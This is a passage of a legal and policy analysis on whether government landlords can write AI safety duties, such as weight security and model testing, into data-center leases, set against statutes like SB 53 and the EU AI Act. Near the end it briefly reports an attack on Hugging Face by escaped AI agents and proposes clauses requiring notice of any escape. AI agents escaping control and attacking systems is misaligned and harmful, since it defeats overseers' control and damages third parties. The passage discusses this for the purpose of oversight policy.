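The discount would also make the False Claims Act more useful. This federal law lets the government recover triple damages plus penalties. Doran and colleagues warn that developers on federal land who give the government inaccurate information may face liability under it, as well as suspension or debarment from federal contracting. The Act is hard to apply to an ordinary lease because the tenant pays the government and submits few claims for money. It would be easier to apply to a false certificate that lowered the rent, since it also covers false statements that reduce what someone owes the government. It can also apply to a person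 who causes someone else to make the false statement, so a developer that knowingly gave its landlord false testing records might be liable even though it never signed the federal lease.

Debarment would hurt some lessees more than others. Amentum, at Savannah River, depends on government contracts for its income, while an investment firm like Carlyle has many other sources. Neither penalty would apply to a tenant that admitted its report was late.

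For small breaches, a well-drafted lease can work better than a statute because the landlord can respond proportionately within days, while an attorney general has to decide whether a three-week delay is worth a lawsuit.

The comparison changes if a developer releases a model while officials are still holding it back. A charge of $100,000 a day would come to $3 million over a month, far less than the illustrative $1 billion the developer would gain by not waiting. A statute could let officials seek an injunction against the developer itself, and a company that ignores a court order risks much heavier sanctions. The government could also ask a court to enforce the promises in its lease, but that order would normally bind the lessee, who may have no control over the model. To stop the release, officials would need either a statute or a direct agreement with the developer.

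## Legal limits on conditions in government contracts and leases

An agency may lack the legal power to include a term in a lease even when the developer is willing to sign. The Constitution gives Congress control of federal property, so a department can lease land only under a statute and only on the kinds of terms that the statute permits. Those terms must also comply with other federal laws and respect the tenant's constitutional rights. A duty to protect model weights at the site easily meets these requirements. A duty to let officials test models is more open to challenge, and its chances in court depend mostly on whether it is limited to models trained on the leased land.

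### What the leasing statutes allow

The military leases land under 10 U.S.C. 2667, which supports the Army's enhanced use leases. The Energy Department has two main leasing powers. Section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act gives it a general power to lease property, and the Hall Amendment, which Congress passed in 1993, covers unneeded land at sites that the department is closing or reconfiguring.

| | Military land (section 2667) | Energy Department land (Hall Amendment) | Energy Department land (section 161g) |
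|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the terms | What the secretary "considers will promote the national defense", or the public interest | What the secretary considers "appropriate to promote national security or the public interest" | None stated; the department may lease "as provided in this chapter" |
| Length | Five years, or longer if the secretary finds that this serves the same aims | 10 years, plus an option to renew for longer on a similar finding | No limit stated |
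| Rent | At least fair market value, in cash or in kind | Can be below market value | No rule stated |

A duty to let officials check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon fits the wording of section 2667 and the Hall Amendment, because both laws let the secretary judge what is useful. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, but they still respect a choice that Congress has left to an official. To challenge the duty, a tenant would therefore have to show that the secretary's judgment was unreasonable or outside the statute's purpose.

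The Supreme Court limited the phrase "public interest" in 1976, when it considered whether the Federal Power Commission's duty to serve the public interest allowed it to ban job discrimination by power companies. The Court ruled that the phrase takes its meaning from the purposes of the statute and is not a general license to improve society. A clause on political bias in chatbots would be hard to connect with the purposes of a law on idle military property, though testing for national-security risks is much easier to connect with them.

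Section 161g gives less support. Another paragraph of the same section lets the department grant rights-of-way on whatever terms it deems advisable, and a tenant could argue that Congress deliberately left such wording out of the leasing power. The department could answer that any power to lease includes a power to negotiate terms. It could also cite its general authority, elsewhere in the U.S. Code, to sign leases that are "necessary or appropriate to carry out functions" of the Secretary, but it would then have to show that the testing serves one of those functions. Checking whether a model reveals how to build a nuclear weapon clearly does, but checking whether it can hack a bank is further from the department's usual work, although a 2020 law directs the department to run an AI research program.

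The legal basis therefore varies by site. Perkins Coie lists section 161g as one source of authority for the department's AI leases in general and adds the Hall Amendment for Paducah. For that reason alone, a broad evaluation duty might be legally safer at Paducah than at Savannah River. The January 2025 order required each secretary to determine whether the department could lawfully lease a given site for frontier AI infrastructure, but not whether it could lawfully demand each of the ten terms.

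The Hall Amendment also normally requires the Environmental Protection Agency to agree that lease terms for sites on the Superfund list, such as Paducah, are consistent with "safety and the protection of public health and the environment". In context this means safety from contamination, so it would be hard to use it as authority for testing AI models. In some cases the Energy Department can proceed without the agency's agreement after waiting 60 days, according to the U.S. Code.

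The rules on rent affect how an agency can reward tenants for compliance. At Paducah, the Energy Department could charge less to a tenant that reports its test results on time. The Army cannot charge less than market value, but it could set the normal rent above that level and discount it for compliant tenants, or try to count the testing work as rent in kind. Section 2667 allows payment through services "relating to activities that will occur on the leased property". That wording could cover testing a model trained at the site, but probably not one trained in another state.

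### What courts have allowed in procurement contracts

Courts have said little about policy conditions in leases of federal land. They have ruled much more often on conditions in procurement contracts, usually after a president imposed them under the Procurement Act, a 1949 law meant to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying and managing property.

In 1978 President Jimmy Carter tried to slow inflation by asking businesses to limit price increases and keep annual pay raises at or below 7%. The standards were voluntary, but a company that wanted a federal contract worth more than $5 million had to certify that it met them. Officials expected the program to reach about $50 billion of federal spending, and labor unions sued to stop it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the condition in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979) because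 it saw a "sufficiently close nexus" between wage and price restraint and likely savings for the government. It reasoned that suppliers would charge less in negotiated contracts and that lower inflation would reduce the government's costs later. Because nobody has a right to a government contract, the court also rejected the argument that the program was compulsory. But it warned that its ruling did not give the president a "blank check".

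Congress's auditor, the GAO, had objected to Carter's program that year. The GAO compared it with affirmative action rules, which let any company compete for a contract by promising a good-faith effort during the work. Carter's rule instead shut out a company because of a lawful choice it had made before the competition began. By the same reasoning, a lease open to any developer that agrees to future testing is easier to defend than one that excludes developers for refusing testing in the past.

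President Bill Clinton went further in 1995 with an order barring agencies from signing contracts over $100,000 with employers that permanently replaced workers during a lawful strike. The Justice Department defended the order by citing *Kahn*'s broad account of the president's power. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1995), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the government's position that it was acting as a buyer, not a regulator. The D.C. Circuit reversed in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), holding that the order conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which lets employers hire permanent replacements. The court noted that federal contractors and their subcontractors employed about 26 million people, or 22% of the labor force, and that Congress had recently failed to pass a bill with the same aim.

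In *UAW-Labor Employment and Training Corp. v. Chao* (2003), the D.C. Circuit later upheld an order by President George W. Bush that required contractors to post notices about workers' rights not to fund some union activities. The court found no conflict with labor law, but it refused to review the order more leniently just because companies could do business elsewhere. It treated the order as regulation because it applied to procurement "across the board, rather than being tailored to any particular setting". The government therefore can't avoid a conflict with a federal statute by putting its rule in a contract.

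### The vaccine mandate

In September 2021 President Joe Biden ordered agencies to include a workplace-safety clause in new federal contracts. The guidance that followed required contractors to ensure that most staff working on or near a federal contract were vaccinated against Covid-19. Biden relied on the Procurement Act, arguing that healthier workers would make contractors more efficient.

The Eleventh Circuit ruled against the mandate in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), a case brought by seven states that regularly bid for federal contracts. It accepted that vaccination might well save the government money, but it read the Act's reference to an economical and efficient system as only a statement of purpose, not a grant of power. The court thought the president could tell agencies how to use powers that Congress had already given them. Those powers let agencies specify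 what they were buying, but not set health standards for the staff of every contractor. The court added that a requirement this large needed clear permission from Congress. It also criticized later D.C. Circuit rulings for making *Kahn*'s nexus test very lenient.

Appeals courts disagreed about the mandate. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) explained that the Fifth and Sixth Circuits had also ruled against it, while the Ninth Circuit's *Mayes v. Biden* (2023) lifted an injunction in Arizona. The ABA Journal reported that the Ninth Circuit thought the Procurement Act gave the president the flexibility he needed. The decision had little practical effect because the government was not enforcing the mandate. Biden ended the mandate in May 2023, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its own opinion as moot. The three rulings against the mandate still stood, but each came at an early stage of its case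 and found only that the challengers were likely to win.

A case about the minimum wage is closer to a lease, because the companies involved paid the government for permits and sold nothing to it. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring many federal contractors to pay at least $15 an hour, and it applied the rule to outfitters that run rafting trips on federal land. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit refused to block the rule for these outfitters, finding that the Procurement Act probably authorized it. Later that year the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the wage requirement. President Trump revoked the requirement in 2025, so the courts never resolved the disagreement.

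### How far these cases apply to leases

The Eleventh Circuit's main objection to the vaccine mandate is weaker against a military lease. The Procurement Act provision that lets the president set policy doesn't mention efficiency, whereas section 2667 includes national defense and the public interest in the grant of power itself, so the secretary doesn't have to infer a power to set such terms. The Hall Amendment has the same advantage. Section 161g lacks it and is therefore the most vulnerable of the three to the court's reasoning.

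A landlord also doesn't need to show that a condition saves money. This makes model testing easier to require, since it would be hard to claim that letting officials examine a chatbot makes federal purchasing cheaper. Another procurement rule quoted in the Georgia case allows restrictive conditions only where an agency needs them or another law authorizes them. That rule applies to buying, so it should not normally limit what a landlord can ask for. But the Army plans to take its rent in computing, which makes the lease partly a purchase, and a losing bidder might argue that the Army has to justify its terms as a buyer would.

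The cases on conflicts with other statutes apply to compute leases in almost the same way. No federal law currently gives developers a right to release a model untested, so a testing clause does not obviously conflict with a statutory right, as Clinton's order did with the employers' right in *Reich*. But Congress could create such a right. If a national AI law guaranteed that developers could release models after doing their own tests, a lease that made them wait for the government's tests could be challenged on the same grounds as Clinton's order.

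The June 2026 executive order on frontier models does not create such a right. Tillipman points out that its section on voluntary testing does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. An agency therefore couldn't cite that section as authority for a release veto. But a president can't repeal the leasing statutes, and the order's disclaimer doesn't change any power those statutes give the secretaries.

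The number of leases matters too. The Eleventh Circuit was reacting to a clause for nearly all federal contractors, and the D.C. Circuit treated uniform clauses as regulation. A testing duty in four or five leases, each with findings about the risks at that site, looks more like something a careful landlord would require. A standard clause for every federal AI lease is fairer to bidders and easier to administer, but a court is more likely to see it as an attempt to regulate the industry without Congress.

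A challenger would probably also point to the Georgia case's list of statutes in which Congress expressly used contracts for policy goals, including minimum wages, clean air and, in a 2018 law, the cybersecurity of suppliers. The judges took the list as evidence that Congress says so plainly when it wants contracts to serve such goals. Congress has passed no comparable law on testing AI models. The government would answer that section 2667 is itself plain about national defense. That answer seems good enough for a limited testing duty but rather weak for an open-ended power to hold back commercial products.

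### The anti-DEI certification

An executive order that the Trump administration issued in January 2025 raises the same questions in a more political setting. It required federal contractors and grant recipients to certify that they ran no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs that violated federal antidiscrimination law. They also had to agree that compliance was material to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue them under the False Claims Act if the certification is false.

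A federal judge in Maryland blocked the certification in February 2025, but the Fourth Circuit let the government enforce it from March and threw out the injunction in February 2026. It reasoned that the certification, on its face, required organizations only to confirm that they obeyed existing law, and that nobody has a free-speech right to break that law. But in 2025 a federal judge in Chicago stopped the Labor Department from enforcing the certification in a suit by Chicago Women in Trades, a nonprofit that trains women for construction jobs. The executive order behind the certification did not explain which programs were illegal, and it covered everything an organization did, including work that no federal grant paid for.

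The administration added a more specific clause for contractors in 2026. In June, Tillipman described litigation over the certification and the clause as a fight about what the government can require as a condition of doing federal business. Tillipman also observes that contractors rarely stop working with the government over such terms, and instead stay and contest them. A developer that wanted a federal site but disliked its testing clause might do the same.

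The Fourth Circuit's reasoning would protect a lease clause asking a tenant to certify that it complies with the AI statutes that apply to it, such as SB 53, because the clause would add no new duty. It would not protect a clause requiring government tests before release, which goes beyond existing American law, so the agency would have to defend the duty itself. Under the Chicago ruling, a term that covers everything a company does, in words the company can't confidently interpret, is vulnerable even when its official purpose is only to enforce the law.

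### The unconstitutional-conditions argument

Behind the Chicago ruling is a constitutional doctrine that could also apply to leases. The argument goes as follows.

1. A government doesn't have to lease its land to anyone, and no developer has a right to a federal site.
2. The government still may not use a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right that it couldn't take away by direct command.
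3. It may decide what its own program is for and set terms that keep the program to that purpose.
4. A term that controls what a participant says outside the program does something else. It uses the benefit as a lever over the participant's own speech.
5. A lease term therefore violates the First Amendment if it controls a developer's protected speech outside the hosted project in a way that a statute could not.

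The leading case for the fourth step is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013. Congress had offered billions of dollars to organizations fighting HIV/AIDS abroad. It barred them from spending the money on promoting prostitution and required them to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The organizations objected only to the second condition, which they feared would make it harder to work with sex workers. The Court agreed with them by six votes to two, reasoning that an organization can keep its federally funded work separate from its other activities but can't adopt a belief only for the funded work.

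Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought that the government could choose partners who shared its aims and that the policy requirement was no more coercive than any other way of choosing suitable ones. The majority conceded that the line between defining a program and controlling speech outside it is not always clear, because the government can describe its program so broadly that any condition seems to fall inside it. A department might claim that the purpose of its leasing program is "safe American AI" and that every model a tenant trains is therefore part of the program. After the 2013 decision, a court would be unlikely to accept that claim without looking at what the department provides, which is land and perhaps power.

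But the argument applies only if the duty restricts or compels speech. Handing a model to testers doesn't make a developer say anything, and in most respects it resembles a safety inspection. Courts are still working out how far AI counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The Sixth Circuit, however, held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. If officials delayed a developer from publishing its weights for anyone to download, the developer could argue that this ruling should extend to weights, although weights are numbers that people can't read as they read code. A developer that only sells access to a model would have a weaker case.

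Reporting duties may be more vulnerable to free speech challenges than testing duties. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the law forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A lease could safely require test scores and incident dates, but requiring the developer to state publicly that its model poses a catastrophic risk would be closer to the California law.

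### Three clauses put to the test

Suppose first that a lease requires the tenant to secure all model weights stored at the site. This is an ordinary term for a landlord to set. Section 2667 already refers to "force protection safeguards" for buildings on military land, and a break-in at a data center on a base is plainly a defense concern. The duty doesn't restrict speech, and it applies only at the site. A tenant might dispute a particular standard as unreasonably expensive, but it would have little chance of persuading a court that the Army can't require security.

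A clause that requires the tenant to submit every model trained at the site for testing is a bit harder to defend, because the model will leave the site and the risks it is tested for will mostly arise elsewhere. But the government is hosting the training, so it can say that it doesn't want its land used to build something dangerous without its knowledge. The clause fits the wording of section 2667 and the Hall Amendment, and it stays within the program under the 2013 decision even if model releases count as speech, so it would probably survive a legal challenge. It would be less likely to survive if it gave officials an unlimited right to delay a release, since the developer could then argue that the government was licensing a publication.

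The same clause could raise a question about property, because weights and test results are valuable trade secrets. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected part of a similar claim by Monsanto, which had given the government confidential data to sell pesticides. The company had no claim to compensation for uses of the data that it had known in advance officials might make. A lease should therefore set out who may see the weights, what they may do with them and when they must delete their copies.

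The third clause covers all of the developer's frontier models, wherever it trains them. The department can still argue that testing serves national defense, and if testing isn't speech, the First Amendment may not bar the clause. The department's statutory authority is the bigger problem. Section 2667 authorizes leases of property, and a company's work on private land in another state has little to do with that property. If a few leases covered most American frontier models, a court might well require the clear permission from Congress that the Eleventh Circuit found missing in the vaccine case.

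The government could argue that hosting terms should also reach models kept elsewhere. Developers move models between sites, so officials can't judge the danger of a model in Kentucky if the company refuses to discuss a closely related one in Texas. This is a good reason to cover versions of a model that the developer trained partly at the site or later derived from that model, but it doesn't justify testing an unrelated model that has never been there.

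This affects the rule suggested earlier, under which a lessee would admit only developers that have a testing agreement with CAISI. Those agreements cover a company's major new models regardless of where it trains them, so a lease that made one compulsory would impose the third clause indirectly. The legal risk is small while developers sign willingly, because a company that already has an agreement has little reason to sue. But a developer that refused to sign could sue. Under a safer version of the rule, such a developer would need only a narrower agreement, limited to the models it trains or runs at the site.

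European governments would face a related limit when they buy computing. EU procurement law requires special contract conditions to be linked to the subject matter of the contract, which, according to the directive's preamble, rules out conditions about a company's general policies. A public body could ask for tests on the model it is buying, but it would struggle to demand tests on everything the supplier makes. The directive doesn't generally apply when a government leases out its own land, so those leases would be governed mainly by national property law and the EU's rules against subsidizing companies through cheap rent.

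### States and cities as landlords

States and cities also own land, ports and power plants that data centers could use. They can lease this property without permission from Congress, but federal law can preempt what they do. The market-participant doctrine gives them some protection, because federal preemption normally applies when a state regulates, not when it manages its own property or buys things as a private owner would.

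The Supreme Court used this distinction in *Boston Harbor* (1993). A Massachusetts agency in charge of cleaning up the harbor required every contractor on the project to accept a union agreement that banned strikes. Employers argued that federal labor law preempted the requirement. The Court unanimously allowed it, because a private owner with a long and expensive project might have wanted the same protection against delays.

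Seven years earlier, in *Gould*, the Court had struck down a Wisconsin law against buying from companies that had broken federal labor law three times within five years. The Court treated the ban as a punishment, rather than the spending choice Wisconsin said it was, because it was unrelated to the quality or price of what the state was buying. Federal labor law already had its own penalties, and Wisconsin could not add another through its purchasing.

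A case about a landlord in California falls between these two. The Port of Los Angeles leases its terminals to shipping companies. To get trucking companies to sign agreements about off-street parking and signs on their trucks, it barred these tenants, under threat of criminal penalties, from admitting trucks from companies that hadn't signed. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that a federal trucking law preempted the parking and sign requirements, mainly because a private landlord can't threaten anyone with jail. A state that told its data center tenants to exclude developers without testing agreements would be using nearly the same structure, so it should enforce the rule only through ordinary lease remedies.

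A government can sometimes set stricter safety terms as a landlord than the law would let it impose as a regulator. Federal law bars local governments from restricting cell towers over radio emissions that meet federal standards. In 2002 the Second Circuit nevertheless allowed a New York school district to hold a phone company to tighter emission limits in the lease of a school roof. The district was deciding about one building it owned, not setting a policy for its area. The case is perhaps the best precedent for a safety clause in a state AI lease.

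If Congress preempts SB 53, California could respond by putting the law's duties into leases of state land. Adding all of them to every state lease and applying them to the tenant's models everywhere looks like *Gould*, because the state would be using property decisions to set policy for the whole industry. A single state agency with one large campus has a better argument for requiring security for the weights stored there and prompt notice of any escaped agent, since a private owner would also worry about liability and damage to its property. It is less certain that the agency could require testing of models trained at the campus. The state would need evidence that the tests protect its interests as owner, and national-security risks are mainly the federal government's concern.

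The Constitution's protection of interstate commerce may also limit a state's control over a model after it leaves the state's computers. In a 1984 case, Alaska had required companies that bought its timber to process it in the state before shipping it. Four Supreme Court justices concluded that Alaska could set terms for the sale but could not use them to control what buyers did with the logs afterwards. A lease that dictates how a developer sells its model across the country could face a similar objection, although a testing duty need not favor local business, as Alaska's rule openly did.

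The wording of the federal law would matter more than any of these cases. Under the market-participant doctrine, courts assume that Congress doesn't mean to interfere when states manage their own property, unless Congress says otherwise. A bill that preempted state "laws and regulations" on AI would leave room for lease terms unless it also named contract conditions. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to recommend a preemption bill, but not to propose preempting state laws on data center infrastructure or on states' own purchase and use of AI. A bill with those exceptions would probably preserve site-security terms in state leases. Developers could still argue that a duty to test models is a rule about AI development, and that the infrastructure exception covers only the building.

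## Speed and flexibility

People who prefer hosting terms to legislation usually argue that officials can put a duty into a contract sooner than a legislature can pass it, and can adjust it more easily afterwards. The dates partly support both claims, but the comparison depends on which dates are used. Officials can write a lease term in days, but it has no effect until a company signs. They can change the next lease much more easily than one they have already signed.

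### From solicitation to signature

The Energy Department's current program began with a request for information in April 2025. In July the department chose four sites, and over the next few months it asked for proposals at each. Perkins Coie dates the last of these requests, for Paducah, to October 31, though the department announced it on November 4 in *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). The table also includes Portsmouth, which was not one of the four.

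| Site | Solicitation or first notice | Latest result | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | September 8, 2025 | Selection expected December 19, 2025 | 3 (planned) |
| Oak Ridge | September 30, 2025 | Proposals turned down, August 2026 | 11 |
| Savannah River | September 30, 2025 | Amentum chosen for lease talks, July 20, 2026 | 10 |
| Paducah | November 4, 2025 | Brookfield chosen, July 29, 2026 | 9 |
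| Portsmouth | November 17, 2025 | First 189 acres leased by April 29, 2026 | 5 |

Idaho had the earliest request and the tightest schedule, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025). Seven months after the expected selection date, ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) described the Department of Energy's projects in Kentucky, Ohio and South Carolina but mentioned none in Idaho.

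The Paducah arrangement is less settled than it looks. Tamborrino (2026) reported in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* that the companies and the department said they had signed a partnership. A month later, a department spokesman told Pounds that officials were still working to complete and sign leases there.

Portsmouth is the quickest case and has an actual lease. The Department of Energy's *CX-270875* (2025), an environmental notice, proposed leasing 189 acres. Five months later, the department's second notice, *CX-270956* (2026), reported that Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC had leased them for an AI campus. The lease covers only the first batch of land under a phased agreement, which probably explains why officials were still negotiating leases at Portsmouth in August.

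Five months is fast, but this lease is weak evidence of how quickly safety terms could be negotiated. A Department of Energy fact sheet (2026) lists what SB Energy promised in Ohio, including new power plants, grid upgrades, faster cleanup and $40 million for nearby communities. It lists nothing on model security or testing. A lease with a disputed testing clause would presumably take longer.

Unlike a statute, hosting terms can impose duties only if a company bids for the site, and sometimes none does. In October 2025 the Air Force offered leases of up to 50 years at five bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* reported that no company submitted a proposal for one of them, Arnold in Tennessee, by the May 29 deadline.

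### From bill to binding duty

| Source of the duty | Introduced | Text adopted | Developers bound | Months from introduction to binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2, 2025 | 51 |
| California SB 53 | January 7, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 22 |
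| Lease terms of Executive Order 14141 | Not applicable | January 14, 2025 | Never | None |

Executive Order 14141 and California's SB 53 started within a week of each other. The order contained ten lease terms on the day Biden signed it, while SB 53 gained its main transparency duties only through amendments in July 2025. But Trump revoked the order before any company had signed a lease on those terms. SB 53 has bound developers since January 1, 2026, which was also the order's target date for starting construction.

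Counting from January 2025 slightly understates how long California took. Its legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The state's frontier AI law took effect 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. Estimates of how long a statute takes should include the risk that the first attempt fails.

The EU's record is the best evidence for the claim that legislation is slow. The AI Office could not fine the provider of a general-purpose model until August 2026, 63 months after the Commission proposed the Act. Part of this delay has little to do with frontier models, because the 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added such duties to its version in June 2023, and they began to apply 26 months later. Legislators also chose to delay the duties by giving companies a year to prepare, putting off enforcement for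 another year, and allowing models already on the market until August 2027 to comply.

Even after a lease is signed, a testing duty that covers only models trained at the site has no practical effect until the site has working chips. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts at PORTS-Pike, a tenth of its planned capacity there, in 2028. That is at least 25 months after the Department of Energy proposed the lease, about twice as long as SB 53 took to go from introduction to taking effect. At Paducah, the department expects construction to finish in 2031, while Tamborrino reports 2032. A drafter could avoid most of this wait by requiring the developer to sign a testing agreement before construction starts, if the developer is known by then.

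Most of the delay in the leasing program came from picking sites, comparing bidders and finding electricity, which agencies would have had to do even if the leases had no safety clauses. An agency already in negotiations could add a safety clause in weeks. Contracts that don't involve land can be faster still. The AI Safety Institute signed its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, ten months after the government announced that it would create the institute. If speed is the main aim, a direct agreement with the developer is a better tool than a lease, although the government then has no site to offer in return.

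### Changing a lease after signing

A lease is an agreement, so normally neither side can change it alone. In July 1993 the Energy Department leased parts of the same Ohio and Kentucky sites, Portsmouth and Paducah, to the United States Enrichment Corporation. The two parties amended that lease more than 13 years later, through the Department of Energy's *Supplemental Agreement No. 1 to the Lease Agreement* (2006). If the first change to an AI lease signed in 2026 took as long, it would come in 2039.

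Changing the lease for an AI campus would probably require consent from more than the landlord and the tenant. Lenders who take a lease as security usually insist on approving changes to it. At PORTS-Pike, imposing a new duty on OpenAI would also require changing its 20-year lease with SB Energy, to which the department is not a party.

Under section 2667, a military lease must let the secretary revoke it at any time, unless the secretary finds that omitting this power would promote national defense or serve the public interest. The government can use the power to seek new clauses at any point during the lease. But tenants and lenders will resist it, so officials who want a large data center will be under pressure to make that finding and give up the power.

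Renewal gives the government another chance to set safety terms, but it comes late. McDonald and colleagues report that the Idaho site would have an initial operating period of at least ten years, with renewals considered after a formal review. The department planned to use the Hall Amendment at Portsmouth, so a secretary could withhold the finding needed for a longer renewal unless the tenant accepted better safety terms. But if the department has already promised the renewal, the tenant has no reason to accept new terms.

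### Standards "as updated"

A lease can change without a new signature if it refers to a standard that somebody else maintains. The security term in Executive Order 14141 could have worked this way.

The tenant would promise to meet the standards that Commerce had designated, "as updated". When the AI Safety Institute published better guidance on, say, protecting saved copies of a partly trained model, Commerce would designate it, and the tenant would then have perhaps a year to comply. Without the words "as updated", the tenant could insist on the edition in force when it signed.

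A serious objection to this arrangement is that the tenant accepts an obligation without knowing how large it will be. The institute could later revise guidance meant to stop criminals so that it aims to stop a foreign intelligence service, which might require different buildings. The institute would write the standard without paying for any of the work. A future administration might also use the updates to add duties that have little to do with security, and the tenant would have agreed to them in advance.

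Government buyers have faced a milder version of this problem. The Pentagon's standard cybersecurity clause tells contractors to follow the edition of a NIST standard that is current when the government issues the solicitation, so a new edition applies only to later solicitations. Even so, in May 2024, about two weeks before NIST published a new edition, the Pentagon ordered contractors to stay on the old one to give them time to prepare.

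A lease could limit the tenant's risk by confining updates to physical and computer security and capping their cost. If the cap were 1% of the original investment in any five years, the tenant of a one-gigawatt site costing $44 billion, Epoch AI's typical figure, would pay at most $440 million for upgrades in that period. The government would have to pay for anything beyond that or deduct it from the rent. Lenders can plan around a known maximum, but the cap might stop the government from demanding an expensive upgrade just when the threat had grown.

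The evaluation term was in a separate memorandum that the two sides could revise without amending the lease. Both would have to agree to a change in the testing schedule, but the lenders probably wouldn't need to be involved.

### How statutes leave room for change

Legislatures face the same problem and often solve it by setting the duty in law and leaving the details to others. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is in the statute, while a code of practice sets out how a company can meet it. Independent experts, with comments from developers and others, began drafting the code in September 2024 and published it in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Nine months is longer than a contract negotiation usually takes, but it is a quarter of the time the Act took to pass.

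The AI Office can have the code revised without asking the Parliament for a new law, which makes the code the closest statutory equivalent of an "as updated" clause. The objection about open-ended duties applies less to the code, because a developer that dislikes a new version can decline to sign and show that it complies in some other way. If the code proves inadequate, the Commission can impose common rules instead. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six.

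New York gave its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. State procedure normally requires at least 60 days of public comment, but an agency can adopt an emergency rule that takes effect immediately and lasts up to 90 days. The department might be able to impose a temporary reporting rule on every large developer faster than a federal agency could finish negotiating one lease.

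California gave its officials less room to change the rules. Developers must review their safety frameworks every year, so the details can change quickly, but the companies decide what those changes are. The state's technology department can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. An ordinary California law generally takes effect on the January 1 after the legislature passes it, unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent.

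A statute that delegates well can be adjusted about as quickly as a lease, and the change applies to every covered developer at once. But a code of practice can only explain duties already in the Act, and an agency that goes beyond its powers may lose in court. A landlord can add an entirely new duty to a lease if the tenant agrees.

### A new risk and the next agreement

The strongest case for contracts comes from the escaped agents' attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack as a loss of control. If California's legislature amends the law to require such reports through an ordinary bill in 2027, the amendment will take effect on January 1, 2028, about 17 months after the disclosure.

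The federal government could have moved much faster through lease terms than through statute at Savannah River, where NNSA had not yet agreed on a lease. Its lawyers could have drafted a paragraph requiring isolated networks for hacking tests and immediate notice of any escape, and proposed it at the next meeting without a vote in Congress or a public comment period. The clause could also have been very specific, since it had to suit only one site and a few companies.

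Paducah, Fort Bliss and Dugway also had no signed lease in the latest official accounts, so a clause drafted in response to the July attack could in principle still apply to all four projects.

But the new clause could not cover the 189 acres at Portsmouth, which the department had leased by April. This gap is awkward because OpenAI is the customer there, and it announced its agreement with SB Energy on August 17, weeks after disclosing the attack. The department could ask for the clause when it leases the next batch of land, but SB Energy could refuse to add it to the first lease. The clause also would not cover OpenAI's other data centers or companies that have no federal site. An amendment to SB 53 would cover a developer's frontier models wherever the developer tested them.

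Some statutory regimes also addressed this kind of risk before the attack. A year earlier, the EU's code of practice had listed loss of control among the risks that its signatories must assess. The Commission could start asking questions under the existing Act, even though lawyers still dispute how the research exemption applies. A broad duty that regulators can apply to unforeseen events may be more useful than a precise clause adopted after the first such event.

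Officials also get fewer chances to write a new clause as the building boom slows. The Army's latest offer closes in January 2027, and a company that signs a 25-year lease that year can keep its original terms until 2052.

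## Public accountability

Public accountability has four parts: a chance for people to comment on a duty before officials set it, publication of the duty once it binds someone, outside review of how officials apply it, and a remedy for people who signed nothing if a company breaks the duty. Statutes do much better than leases on comment and publication. Their advantage is smaller on remedies, because most AI statutes, like leases, leave enforcement to officials.

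### Comment before officials set a duty

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to take public comments on a proposed rule, but section 553(a)(2) of title 5 exempts matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts". An Army data center lease involves both public property and a contract, so the Army could adopt a standard testing clause for all such leases without taking public comments.

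Courts apply the exemption only where the property or contract is clearly and directly involved, so it covers a clause on the leased site more easily than one on models that a developer trains on private land. In 1969 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, urged Congress to repeal the exemption. Congress kept it, but several agencies, including the Interior Department, which manages most federal land, promised to take comments anyway. An agency can withdraw such a promise, as the Department of Health and Human Services did in 2025 after more than 50 years. These promises also provide little opportunity to comment on a single negotiated lease, because such a lease usually isn't a rule.

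The government sets its purchasing terms more openly. A separate statute generally requires agencies to publish a new procurement policy for comment 60 days before it takes effect if the policy concerns spending appropriated money and significantly affects contractors. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, proposed an AI contract clause covering data control and ideological output. According to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, technology companies quickly objected that the clause was vague and threatened their intellectual property. The statute doesn't cover leases under which the tenant pays rent, so a safety clause in a lease of federal land could get less public scrutiny than a clause in a contract to buy AI.

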